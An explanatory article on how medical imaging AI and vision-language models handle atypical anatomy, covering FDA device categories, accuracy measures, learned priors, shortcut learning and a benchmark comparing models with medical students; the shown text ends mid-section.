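# Medical Imaging AI and Scans That Contradict the Textbook

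## What an atypical scan is and how imaging AI is used

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, ultrasound, mammograms, and images of tissue on microscope slides. Developers build most of it by machine learning. They collect many images labelled by doctors and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. Most of the images come from patients whose bodies and diseases look much as they do in a textbook. Good average performance does not show how well the software handles patients who look different.

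One such patient has a horseshoe kidney. Before birth, the two kidneys fused at their lower ends, forming a single U-shaped organ that crosses in front of the aorta, the body's main artery. About 1 person in 500 has one. Many have no symptoms and learn of it from a scan for another complaint, though a surgeon would want to know before operating on the aorta. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, on images of fused kidneys. In 96% of cases, the answer was two separate kidneys.

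A program that ignored the image and always answered "two" would be correct for more than 99 patients in 100, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a model can read the scans of the few patients for whom that answer is wrong.

"Typical" here means what most patients' scans or tissue look like. "Atypical" means a real difference from that in anatomy, in how a disease looks, or in changes after treatment.

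### Five ways a scan can contradict the textbook

Some scans are atypical because the person's anatomy is unusual. Examples include a horseshoe kidney, extra fingers, and situs inversus, in which the organs are arranged in a complete mirror image, with the heart on the right. The person may be healthy, but the unusual anatomy can cause trouble if they develop another problem and the doctor or the software looks for it in the usual place. In situs inversus, for example, the appendix is on the left.

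A common disease can also look unusual. Pneumonia normally shows on a chest X-ray as a hazy patch with soft edges, but in children it sometimes forms a round, well-defined ball that resembles a tumour.

The opposite confusion, a rare disease that looks like a common one, tends to be more dangerous. One uncommon form of lung cancer spreads along the air sacs instead of growing as a lump, and it can look like pneumonia on an X-ray. Pneumonia clears over some weeks of treatment and the cancer does not, which is often how doctors tell them apart. A model that receives a single image cannot make that comparison.

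Some scans are also atypical because surgery or an implant has altered the body. After a surgeon removes a lung, fluid gradually fills the space and that half of the chest turns white on an X-ray. A large build-up of fluid around a diseased lung also turns half the chest white. Radiologists tell the two apart partly by reading the patient's record and partly by checking the heart's position, since it shifts towards the white side after a lung is removed but away from it when built-up fluid pushes on it.

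Finally, the image itself may be faulty. If someone stores a chest X-ray flipped left to right, a typical patient's heart appears on the right, as it does in situs inversus. This case belongs with the others because the software analyzes the image and cannot examine the patient. No simple rule covers both cases, since the correct response is to trust the image over the textbook in situs inversus but to doubt the image when it has been flipped.

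Each variant is rare. Mayer and colleagues give rates of 1 in 800 to 1 in 2,700 births for extra digits and about 1 in 10,000 people for situs inversus. But there are a great many variants, so having at least one is more common than having any particular one. As a hypothetical example, if fifty unrelated variants each affected 1 person in 500, the chance of having none would be 0.998 to the 50th power, or about 90%, and nearly one person in ten would have at least one. The true share could be well above or below that, since real variants differ in frequency and some occur together. The calculation also leaves out previous surgery and implants, which are common among the people hospitals scan.

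A hospital that scans the abdomens of 20,000 people a year should expect to see about 40 horseshoe kidneys. Any one radiologist in a large department may go months without seeing one, while software that runs on every scan will process one nearly every week.

### What goes in, what comes out and who acts on it

Most products on the market are task-specific models, built for a single imaging job such as marking bleeding on head CT. US regulators classify them largely by the type of output they give the doctor.

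If triage software's analysis of a new scan suggests something urgent, the software alerts a designated list of clinicians, and a radiologist opens that scan sooner. Under the federal rule, which FindLaw reprints, the software may not point to a location in the image or remove any case from the reading queue. The entry for one type of triage product in *Product Classification*, a US Food and Drug Administration database, likewise limits the output to triage and notification. A radiologist therefore still reads every scan. When triage software misses an atypical bleed, the direct effect is delay, because the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue, possibly behind less urgent scans that the software moved up.

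Detection aids take the same sort of image and mark it, for instance by circling a possible lung nodule. The radiologist looks at the marks while reading the scan and decides how much weight to give them. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), the order that set the current rules for several of these products, states that they are not meant to replace a radiologist's review, to triage, or to recommend a diagnosis. A related category does help with diagnosis. It provides information about how suspicious for cancer a lesion found on the scan is, while the clinical user makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment, according to *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

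These categories can look similar, and a commenter on the 2020 order asked the FDA to classify three examples. The FDA replied that software marking regions of interest is a detection aid, software giving a quantitative measure of disease risk is probably a diagnosis aid, and software suggesting an order for the worklist is probably triage.

Draft-report generators write the text that a radiologist would otherwise dictate from an image. Aidoc's First Read, for example, drafts preliminary reports for chest X-rays, which a radiologist must then check against the image and correct. It received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation gives the product priority in FDA review but does not permit its sale. Full reports pose an additional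 risk for atypical patients because they include descriptions of normal structures, and each description could give the textbook anatomy instead of the patient's. A triage alert for bleeding, by contrast, doesn't include the position of the heart.

General VLMs, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accept any image with any question and answer in prose. Medical versions include Google's MedGemma. Whoever typed the question acts on the answer. That person may be a radiologist, a family doctor, a student or the patient, and no queue guarantees that a specialist will look at the scan afterwards. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) found that as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. Anyone who reads scans with a general chatbot is therefore using a tool that the FDA has not authorised as a medical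 device. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for comment on how to assess and monitor generative devices.

Pathology models work on tissue instead of scans. A laboratory cuts a biopsy into thin slices, stains them and mounts them on glass, and a scanner turns each slide into a very large digital image. The software analyzes the image and reports the presence, location and characteristics of areas that may matter. The pathologist makes the diagnosis. The eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* requires the label to describe the software as an adjunct to a complete standard evaluation of the slide.

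So in each of the regulated categories, the output goes to a clinician rather than directly to the patient. That may be changing in Europe. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reported that the breast-screening software Vara gained a European certification in September 2026 that lets it report normal exams in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. The source is a short item on a trade site, and the conditions attached to the certificate matter greatly. If the account is right, a patient could be sent home with a cancer that the software classed as normal tissue, without any radiologist having looked at the images.

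### How many products there are

By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices, 1,104 of them in radiology, according to trade-press figures cited in the consultancy IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA's own list, updated on 4 September 2026, has 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June. Mesko counts 1,230 of those in radiology, or 76%. Annual authorisations on the same list rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

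Other counts for the end of 2025 are one or two per cent lower, a difference too small to matter here. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found 1,430 devices, with 1,094 in radiology and only 9 in pathology. The counts differ partly because of how the FDA compiles its list. Staff look for AI-related terms in public summaries of authorised devices, so they can miss a product whose summary omits such terms. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* also carries a notice that devices without a published summary at the time of data collection will be added in a later update.

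The total counts products, including AI that manufacturers build into the scanner itself. It does not show how many hospitals use each product or how many patients it has been used on. Authorisation also does not prove that a device benefits patients. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for each of the 1,357 devices cleared by 5 December 2025. He could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, and 3 to an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

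### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Studies of imaging AI mostly report accuracy instead, using a few standard measures. Suppose a triage product for bleeding in the brain processes 1,000 head CT scans, 100 of which show bleeding. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| No bleeding | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |

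A false negative is a patient with the finding whom the software misses, and a false positive is a patient without it whom the software flags. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the software flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whom the software does not flag, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. A third of the alerts (45 of 135) are still false, because patients without bleeding outnumber those with it nine to one.

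Both figures are averages over all the patients in the test. If 80 of the 100 bleeds were typical, and the software caught 78 of those and 12 of the 20 atypical ones, its sensitivity would be 97.5% for typical bleeds and 60% for atypical ones. The published figure would still be 90%, and a reader could not work out the two separate rates from it.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the alert threshold. The software usually gives each scan a score, and the manufacturer picks the score above which the software raises an alert. With a lower threshold, the product catches more bleeds but sends more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 scans above contain 90,000 possible pairs of one bleeding and one bleed-free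 scan. If the bleeding scan has the higher score in 86,400 of them, the AUC is 0.96.

The FDA entry for triage software mentions an AUC above 95%, but a product can reach that figure while failing on a small group of patients. An AUC can mask such a failure even more easily than a sensitivity can. Suppose that 95 of the 100 bleeds are typical and the model ranks them with an AUC of 0.98, while its scores for the other 5 are no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. The combined AUC is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.956, which is still above 95%.

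## Theory: why a model can overrule what the image shows

A model's answer depends on both the image and how often each answer was correct in its training data. The second influence is called the learned prior, which is the probability the model assigns to each answer before taking the image into account. Favoring common findings is sensible, and radiologists do it too. Bayes' rule gives the correct weight for each influence, so it helps distinguish appropriate caution about a rare finding from a failure to use clear evidence in the image.

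### Bayes' rule and the fused kidney

In odds form, the rule is one multiplication:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this image would be if the kidneys were fused than if they were separate. A horseshoe kidney occurs in 1 person in 500, so the odds before the scan are 1 to 499. Suppose the model picks up a weak sign with a ratio of 50, perhaps a kidney that sits a little low and close to the spine. The odds of fusion become 50 to 499, a probability of 9%, so "two separate kidneys" is still the better answer. The two answers are equally probable at a ratio of 499, and a ratio of 10,000 raises the probability of fusion to 95%.

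Counting patients shows where the 9% comes from. The hospital has 20,000 abdominal scans and 40 horseshoe kidneys a year. Suppose the weak sign appears in 90% of fused kidneys and 1.8% of separate ones (percentages invented to give a ratio of 50). It would then appear in 36 patients with a fused kidney and about 359 without one, so about 9% of the patients with the sign would have a fused kidney. A sign with a ratio of 10,000 that appeared in the same 36 patients would appear in only about 2 of the other 19,960.

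The same arithmetic applies to real products. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes a model that detects collapsed lungs with a specificity of 97%. If 1% of patients have the condition, only 12.5% of its alerts are correct. These figures imply that an alert has a likelihood ratio of about 14, which is high enough to help decide which scans to read first but far too low for a diagnosis.

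A clear CT slice through the band of tissue that joins the kidneys should have a likelihood ratio far above 50, because separate kidneys almost never produce that picture. The images in the test by Mayer and colleagues were clear enough for three medical students to answer 83% of the questions about atypical anatomy correctly. When a model answers "two" to an image like that, either it extracted too little from the image, for example by treating a likelihood ratio of 10,000 as 50, or it overweighted the prior. A model that behaved as if fused kidneys occurred once in a million people would give fusion a probability of only 1%, even with a likelihood ratio of 10,000.

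It is hard to tell whether a vision-language model extracts too little from the image or gives too much weight to its prior. Mayer and colleagues found that the models' internal representations separated typical from atypical images only weakly, and that differences between body regions were larger. That points to poor extraction, though they averaged features across each image, which could have blurred a small local difference. When they reversed the expectation in the text prompt, the models failed on typical images instead. This looks like an overweighted prior, but poor extraction could produce the same result, because the prompt determines the answer when the image contributes a likelihood ratio close to 1.

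### A heart on the wrong side

Always trusting the image would also be a mistake. When a chest X-ray shows the heart on the right, the patient may have situs inversus (about 1 person in 10,000), or someone may have flipped the film. If 1 film in 2,000 were flipped (an illustrative rate), 10,000 films would include about one from a patient with situs inversus and five flipped films of typical patients. Both explanations predict the same picture, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and their relative probability depends only on the priors. The probability of situs inversus would therefore be about one in six.

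The probability of situs inversus depends heavily on the assumed flip rate. It would be 5% at a rate of 1 in 500 and 67% at 1 in 20,000. Radiology Masterclass' teaching page *Dextrocardia with situs inversus* supports a probability towards the lower end, since it warns that labelling errors are more common than dextrocardia (a heart that points to the right), but it gives no rate. The page shows two similar films, one from a patient with situs inversus and one that a radiographer had flipped and mislabelled. Clinicians told the patients apart by feeling which side of the chest the heartbeat was on.

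Studying the same film harder does not show whether the patient has situs inversus or the film was flipped, because the stomach's gas bubble appears on the right in both cases. If the heart is on the right and the bubble is on the left, a flip alone cannot explain the image. The heart alone may be reversed, or something may have pushed it across. Barnes and Garcia (2014), in *An Abnormal Chest Radiograph*, discuss these alternatives and advise that a single chest film cannot diagnose dextrocardia.

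An older film is much better evidence. If it also shows the heart on the right, the flip explanation requires that film to have been flipped by accident too, which has a probability of 1 in 2,000. The odds of situs inversus rise from 1:5 to 400:1, a probability of over 99%. If the older film shows the heart on the left, situs inversus becomes very unlikely. Both results assume that the errors are independent, which would be false if one badly configured machine flipped everything.

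The side marker, a letter showing the patient's right or left side, is less reliable. If the image is flipped, a metal letter placed in the X-ray beam flips with the anatomy and reads backwards, which reveals the error. A letter that someone adds on a computer afterwards can be wrong. *Situs inversus on flipped and incorrectly labelled chest x-ray* (Knipe, 2014) describes a 30-year-old woman who had situs inversus and whose film was also mirrored, with the "R" over her left side. The two reversals cancel, so on a film like hers the heart appears in the textbook position and the wrong letter matches it. A film from nine months earlier showed her true anatomy, which no model could have worked out from the mirrored film alone.

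Developers sometimes deliberately discard left-right information. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect 30 findings on chest X-rays. At least four of the six leading teams mirrored films during training or averaged their model's predictions over a film and its mirror image. Mirroring is an easy way to get more varied images, and none of the 30 labels records which side the heart is on. It may even help a model detect fluid around a lung in a patient with situs inversus, since the training images show hearts on both sides. But this training does little to teach a model that a reversed heart is unusual.

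### What training rewards

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss. The loss for each scan is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. If 20 of 10,000 abdominal scans show fused kidneys, a model that assigns every patient a 0.2% probability of fusion, regardless of the image, has an average loss of 0.014. A model that assigned every patient 50% would have an average loss of 0.693. So a model can achieve 98% of the possible reduction from 0.693 to zero without using the images.

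The 20 fused kidneys account for most of the remaining loss, so training still pushes the model towards recognising them. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, this would be enough. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) sets out the standard result that an optimal model trained with this loss follows Bayes' rule, giving each label a probability proportional to the likelihood of the image under that label times the label's frequency in the training data. But 20 examples are very few. If the model updates after every 32 images, only about one update in 16 includes a fused kidney. The 20 patients also differ in build, scanner and slice position, and a large model can fit them one by one without learning the shape they share.

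Real models can also learn a stronger prior than their data justify. In *Prior2Posterior*, Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's predicted probabilities over its training images to measure the prior it had in effect learned. In a test on everyday photographs with highly unequal class sizes, the model favoured the most common classes even more than their frequencies warranted. Correcting the outputs for class frequency raised accuracy on a balanced test from 43.4% to 48.7%. Correcting for the measured prior instead raised it to 49.6%, so removing the excess added only a little to the gain.

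That fix works much better on a balanced test than in a hospital. If a model treated fused and separate kidneys as equally likely, the weak sign with a ratio of 50 would give a 98% probability of fusion, and all 359 of the patients with separate kidneys in the earlier example would get a false alarm. The model's prior for separate kidneys is wrong only to the extent that it exceeds their actual frequency among patients who come in for a scan.

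In the chest X-ray contest, accuracy was lower for rarer findings. Dong and colleagues used average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for ranking the true cases at the top. The winning team scored 0.73 on findings present in more than 10% of films and 0.47 on those present in 0.1% to 1%. Part of that drop comes from the measure, because random guessing scores lower on rarer findings. The same team scored 0.83 on the rarest group, but two of the six findings in it have perfect scores, probably because there were hardly any positive films. The other five teams scored between 0.04 and 0.38 on that group.

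A separate problem is that many classifiers must divide 100% probability among their listed classes, even when the right answer is not one of them. These classifiers end in a softmax, a function that, as *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) explains, turns raw scores into a probability distribution over the classes. If the classes are "two kidneys", "one kidney" and "no kidneys", and a horseshoe kidney gets scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%. If every score were 10 lower, as might happen if the image resembled nothing in the training data, the percentages would be the same, because the softmax uses only the differences between scores.

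Chest X-ray models often avoid this by giving a separate yes-or-no probability for each finding, so that all of them can be low. But then a patient with an unlisted disease can look healthy. In the training data that Dong and colleagues describe, a film whose only abnormality was outside the 30 labels got a zero for every label, and they caution that a film with all zeros is not a confirmed normal. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025), on an earlier round of the contest, points out that "No Finding" originally meant none of 14 findings. When the list grew to 26, some of the "No Finding" films turned out to have one of the 12 new findings.

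A vision-language model can write "horseshoe kidney" even if no one put the term on a list of labels. But it has also learned expectations from both text and images, and these are not specific to medicine. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests for them with pictures of 91 familiar animals, each with one extra leg.

### The model that learned to recognise the treatment

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on the next X-ray, and hospital archives contain many images that show both the pneumothorax and the drain.

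*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) audited a pneumothorax model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest films. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that the cases it missed often had no chest drain, so he recorded which pneumothorax films in the test set showed one. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothoraces. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Because a drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, the model performed worse on untreated patients, who still needed a diagnosis.

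This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not part of it. Training to minimize average loss does not discourage the shortcut, because a drain does predict the label. This example also shows that "typical" for a model means typical of its training data. A textbook would illustrate pneumothorax with a collapsed lung and no tube, but such cases were a minority in this collection.

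The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may overstate how much the model relies on the shortcut. Small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them too, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from harder images and how much from the missing cue.

A newer paper, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026), gets closer to the cause by treating the shortcut as a prior. Kina and Petersen built training sets in which 75% of the films with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the films without a pneumothorax had no drain. The odds of pneumothorax were therefore nine times as high on films with a drain as on films without one, and a model that fits such data learns a different prior for each group. They then tested the model on films where the drain shortcut gives the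 wrong answer, which showed either a pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without a pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.23, so given one film of each kind, the model rated the film without a pneumothorax as more likely to have one about 77% of the time.

Bayes' rule suggests correcting for this by dividing the model's odds for each film by the prior odds for that film's group. Suppose half the training films showed a pneumothorax, including 75% of those with a drain and 25% of those without. The model gives a probability of 60% to a film with a drain and 40% to a film without one. For the film with a drain, dividing odds of 3 to 2 by prior odds of 3 to 1 gives 1 to 2, or 33%. For the film without a drain, dividing 2 to 3 by 1 to 3 gives 2 to 1, or 67%, so it now ranks above the film with a drain.

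Kina and Petersen fitted a correction of this kind to the finished model's outputs, and the AUC on the misleading films rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The model must have extracted evidence of collapsed lungs that the prior attached to the drain had outweighed. On films where the drain was a helpful cue, the AUC fell from almost 1 to 0.73, which is probably a fairer measure of how well the model could detect collapsed lungs without that cue. The test set had only 100 films, and the correction works only if someone knows about the shortcut and can tell whether each new film shows a drain.

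Other groups have found the drain effect too. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite a replication on two datasets and another in six models trained on images paired with text. In their own test of one such model, the gap was small, with an AUC of 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without. But the drain labels were unreliable. Of five films they inspected by eye, three were labeled "no drain" but had a visible drain.

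The best counterexample is a commercial model trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 2,557 chest X-ray studies. Its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did not perform meaningfully worse when there was no drain. Labelling drains as a separate finding may have helped the model distinguish the tube from the disease. Performance dropped most for patients who were not upright. This was the only subgroup in the study that the training labels didn't cover, but a pneumothorax is also harder to see when a patient is lying down. The lead author worked for the vendor, and the test X-rays came from the same population as the training data. Still, Oakden-Rayner was a co-author, and the result is good evidence that the drain shortcut is avoidable.

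### Why the test score hardly moves

The drain problem went unnoticed because the scans were labelled only "pneumothorax". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where one label covers several distinct groups of patients, nobody has recorded who is in which group, and the model does badly on some of them.

A model's failures on a group of patients lower its average performance less when the group is rarer. Suppose that 2% of the patients with a disease are atypical, and that a model's sensitivity is 40% for them and 95% for everyone else. Overall sensitivity is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 95% = 93.9%, which is 1.1 percentage points below the figure for typical patients. Even if the model missed every atypical patient, overall sensitivity would be 93.1%.

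Chance alone can move the score by more than that. In a test with 1,000 positive patients, the 95% margin of error around 93.9% is about 1.5 points either way. The missed cases are more informative than the score. The model misses 49 of the 980 typical patients and 12 of the 20 atypical ones, so the atypical patients are 2% of the total but account for a fifth of the misses. Someone who reads through the missed cases, as the radiologist did with the drains, has a fair chance of noticing the pattern.

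Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reproduced the effect under controlled conditions with everyday photographs. They trained a model on broad categories such as "marine mammals" and then removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data. Accuracy fell from 78% to 64% on dolphins but by only 4 points on all marine mammals. They found a similar pattern in a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994, which detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total and are the ones a doctor is most likely to need help with.

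A model's errors also depend on how visible a finding is and how consistently it was labeled, and these sometimes matter more than rarity. In a set of bone and joint X-rays from the same study, metal implants made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the model detected them with an AUC of 0.98, since metal is bright and has sharp edges. Degenerative joint disease was the largest group, at 43%, but had the lowest AUC, 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of those cases were originally labeled abnormal. A model may therefore handle a rare but obvious variant better than a common one that doctors often leave out of their reports.

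A model can also have a good AUC but very low sensitivity. If it gives a patient with a fused kidney a 9% probability of fusion, that scan ranks far above the average patient's 0.2%, which helps the AUC. But software that raises an alert only above 50% would not flag the scan. In the contest that Dong and colleagues describe, the winning model had an average AUC of 0.93 across the 30 findings, but its average sensitivity at a fixed threshold was 0.30.

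Reporting results for each group separately would expose these failures, provided that someone has recorded the groups. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* asks for this and notes that performance differences between groups can exceed 20%. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that the groups on which a model fails don't always match the information developers have, such as age, sex or scanner. For example, a hospital record is unlikely to have a field for whether a patient's kidneys are joined at the bottom.

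Once the groups are known, the test can be small. If a model finds 8 of 20 atypical patients, its true sensitivity for them is very probably between 19% and 64%, far below 95%. Finding the 20 patients is harder. Horseshoe kidneys occur in 1 in 500 people, so a developer who took patients as they came would need about 10,000 scans to collect 20 cases.

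## Controlled tests: typical and unusual anatomy side by side

Mayer and colleagues searched public image collections for rare anatomy instead of waiting for it to appear in routine hospital scans. One source was a teaching site where radiologists post unusual cases. They matched 100 images of atypical anatomy with 100 typical images of the same body parts. They posted the resulting test, AdversarialAnatomyBench, in December 2025 and later revised it. The figures here come from the latest version.

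The two images in each matched pair share a question but have different correct answers, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score about 100% on the typical half and 0% on the atypical half. There are 34 questions, covering 20 parts of the body and seven kinds of imaging: X-ray, CT, MRI, MRI of blood vessels, ultrasound, fluoroscopy (a moving X-ray) and ordinary photographs. The questions are deliberately easy, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. None requires a diagnosis, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from a lack of medical knowledge.

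Mayer and colleagues put the questions to 25 VLMs, all released in 2025, and to three medical students in their third, fourth and sixth years who had little radiology experience. They measured accuracy and the bias rate, which is the share of atypical images for which the answer fits typical anatomy.

| | Accuracy, atypical | Accuracy, typical | Gap in points | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 83.0% | 91.2% | 8.2 | 11.7% |
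| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 79.9% | 36.0 | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.8% | 67.1% | 26.3 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 81.0% | 41.0 | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.0% | 43.9% | 6.9 | 41.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 33.0% | 69.9% | 36.9 | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.0% | 81.1% | 55.1 | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 89.9% | 64.9 | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.0% | 87.0% | 69.0 | 76.0% |

Across all 25 models, mean accuracy was 71% on typical images and 28% on atypical ones, a gap of 43 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives drops of 39–51% for the three best models, relative to their scores on typical images. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, fell from 67.1% to 40.8%, a drop of 26 points, or 39%. The other two lost 36 and 41 points.

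Models that scored well on typical images did not necessarily score well on atypical ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost matched the students on typical anatomy but got three-quarters of the atypical images wrong. Gemma 3 4B had the smallest gap in the table, but only because it did badly on both sets. MedGemma 4B, which has the same architecture but is specialised for medicine, scored 26 points higher than Gemma 3 4B on typical images and 4 points lower on atypical ones, so its medical training did not improve its recognition of unusual anatomy.

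Most of the errors were textbook answers. GPT-5 got 56.1% of the atypical images wrong and gave the typical answer on 49.1%, or about seven in eight of its errors. For hands and feet with extra digits, the models answered "five" in 74% of cases. For patients with a duplicated ureter (the tube from a kidney to the bladder), they gave the usual count of two in 84%. About two-thirds of the students' errors were also textbook answers, but the students made far fewer errors overall.

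These percentages come from few images. Fifteen of the 34 questions have only one atypical image each, and the question about the heart has four. GPT-5 scored zero on 16 of the 34 variants, but for many of those a zero reflects a single missed image. The published 95% interval for GPT-5's atypical accuracy, 38% to 50%, is probably too narrow, because the method resamples images within each question, and a question with one image gives the same result every time. Treating the 100 images as independent patients gives roughly 35% to 54%. The order of the top few models is therefore uncertain, but the weakest student scored 81%, so the gap between the models and the students is secure. The gap between typical and atypical accuracy remained when Mayer and colleagues ran three of the models five times and when they repeated the test with blurred, noisy copies of every image.

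Other limits affect what the result means for patients. Most of the models accept only flat images, so the test reduced each CT or MRI scan to a single slice, whereas a radiologist scrolls through hundreds. Because the images are public, some may have been in the models' training data, which would make the scores too high. All 25 models are also VLMs, so the test gives no evidence either way about task-specific products, such as one that outlines kidneys. Such a product has never been trained on text stating that people have two kidneys, though its training scans would have taught it something similar.

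### Bigger models, warnings and longer reasoning

Mayer and colleagues tried most of the simple fixes that a hospital or developer might think of. Using a larger model barely improved accuracy on atypical images. Between the 2-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model), accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.0% on typical images but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical ones.

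Warnings helped a little. The team told eight models to answer solely from the image and warned them that it might show non-standard anatomy. Accuracy on atypical images rose by 4 to 14 points, except for GLM-4.5V, whose accuracy fell by 6. Even a gain of 14 points would leave GPT-5 below 60%. The team then tried nine other prompts on three models, but none closed the gap. These included having the model describe the image before answering and having it reason in German, in case its bias toward standard anatomy was tied to English text.

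Worked examples did not help either. Before each question, the team showed the model two other images with their correct answers, one typical and one atypical. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) presents this method more favorably. It cites research showing that a model can hold useful visual information without using it, and a good example might correct that. The method may have failed here because two examples were too few or because medical images are harder.

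Longer reasoning has greatly improved models in mathematics and programming, but it did little to improve accuracy on atypical images. GPT-5 scored 42.9%, 43.9% and 43.0% on these images at low, medium and high reasoning settings, while its accuracy on typical images rose from 78.9% to 84.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores on atypical images also changed by no more than 4 points. More reasoning cannot supply a visual detail that the model has not extracted from the image, such as the join between two kidneys.

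The team also let the models answer "Unsure". On average, the models did so for 2.5% of atypical images and 3.1% of typical ones, so an "Unsure" answer was not a sign of unusual anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never gave that answer.

Finally, the team asked two models to draw a box around every kidney, finger or other structure, and then counted the boxes. This meant the models didn't have to state a number, the step at which textbook expectations might override the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes on 83.7% of typical images and 9.9% of atypical ones. Qwen3-VL 235B did so on 57.5% and 18.0%. The expectation of typical anatomy evidently affects where a model places boxes as well as what it writes. But both are general models, and a dedicated detection program might do better.

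### Telling the model to expect the unusual

In the most revealing experiment, Mayer and colleagues reversed the expectation by telling the model that the image probably showed atypical anatomy. They also supplied a specific atypical answer and told the model to answer differently only if it had direct visual evidence. The supplied answer was correct for atypical images. For each typical image, the team took the answer from an atypical image with the same question, so it was wrong.

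GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on atypical images and fell from 80% to 42% on typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 82% on atypical images and fell from 81% to 43% on typical ones. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy changed less, rising from 41% to 50% and falling from 67% to 57%, respectively.

GPT-5's 95% on the unusual half is weak evidence that it can read the scans, because the prompt contained the answer. Its 42% on the typical half is more informative, because the images were the same as before and GPT-5 had been right about most of them until a sentence in the prompt contradicted them. Averaged over both halves, its accuracy rose only from 62% to about 69%, and Gemini's from about 61% to 63%, so the new prompt mostly changed which patients the models got wrong. A model that relied on clear visual evidence would have done well on both halves under either prompt.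 GPT-5 did use the image to some extent, or it would have accepted the false answer every time and scored zero on the typical half.

This can't be used as a fix, since whoever writes the prompt would already need to know the answer. It also suggests a risk in practice, because the text that comes with scan requests is sometimes out of date or belongs to another patient. A VLM that gives so much weight to a sentence could repeat the error in its report even when the image contradicts it.

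### Why caution can look like recognition

Miscounting kidneys matters mainly if it leads to a bad decision, so Mayer and colleagues also wrote clinical questions for 70 of the images. In one, a woman is in premature labour and the hospital has called one team to resuscitate a newborn. The model receives an ultrasound image and must decide whether one team is enough, which it isn't if the image shows twins or triplets.

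The results seem to reverse the main finding. GPT-5 was right on 88.6% of atypical images and 22.9% of typical ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80.0% and 42.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick on 77.1% and 20.0%.

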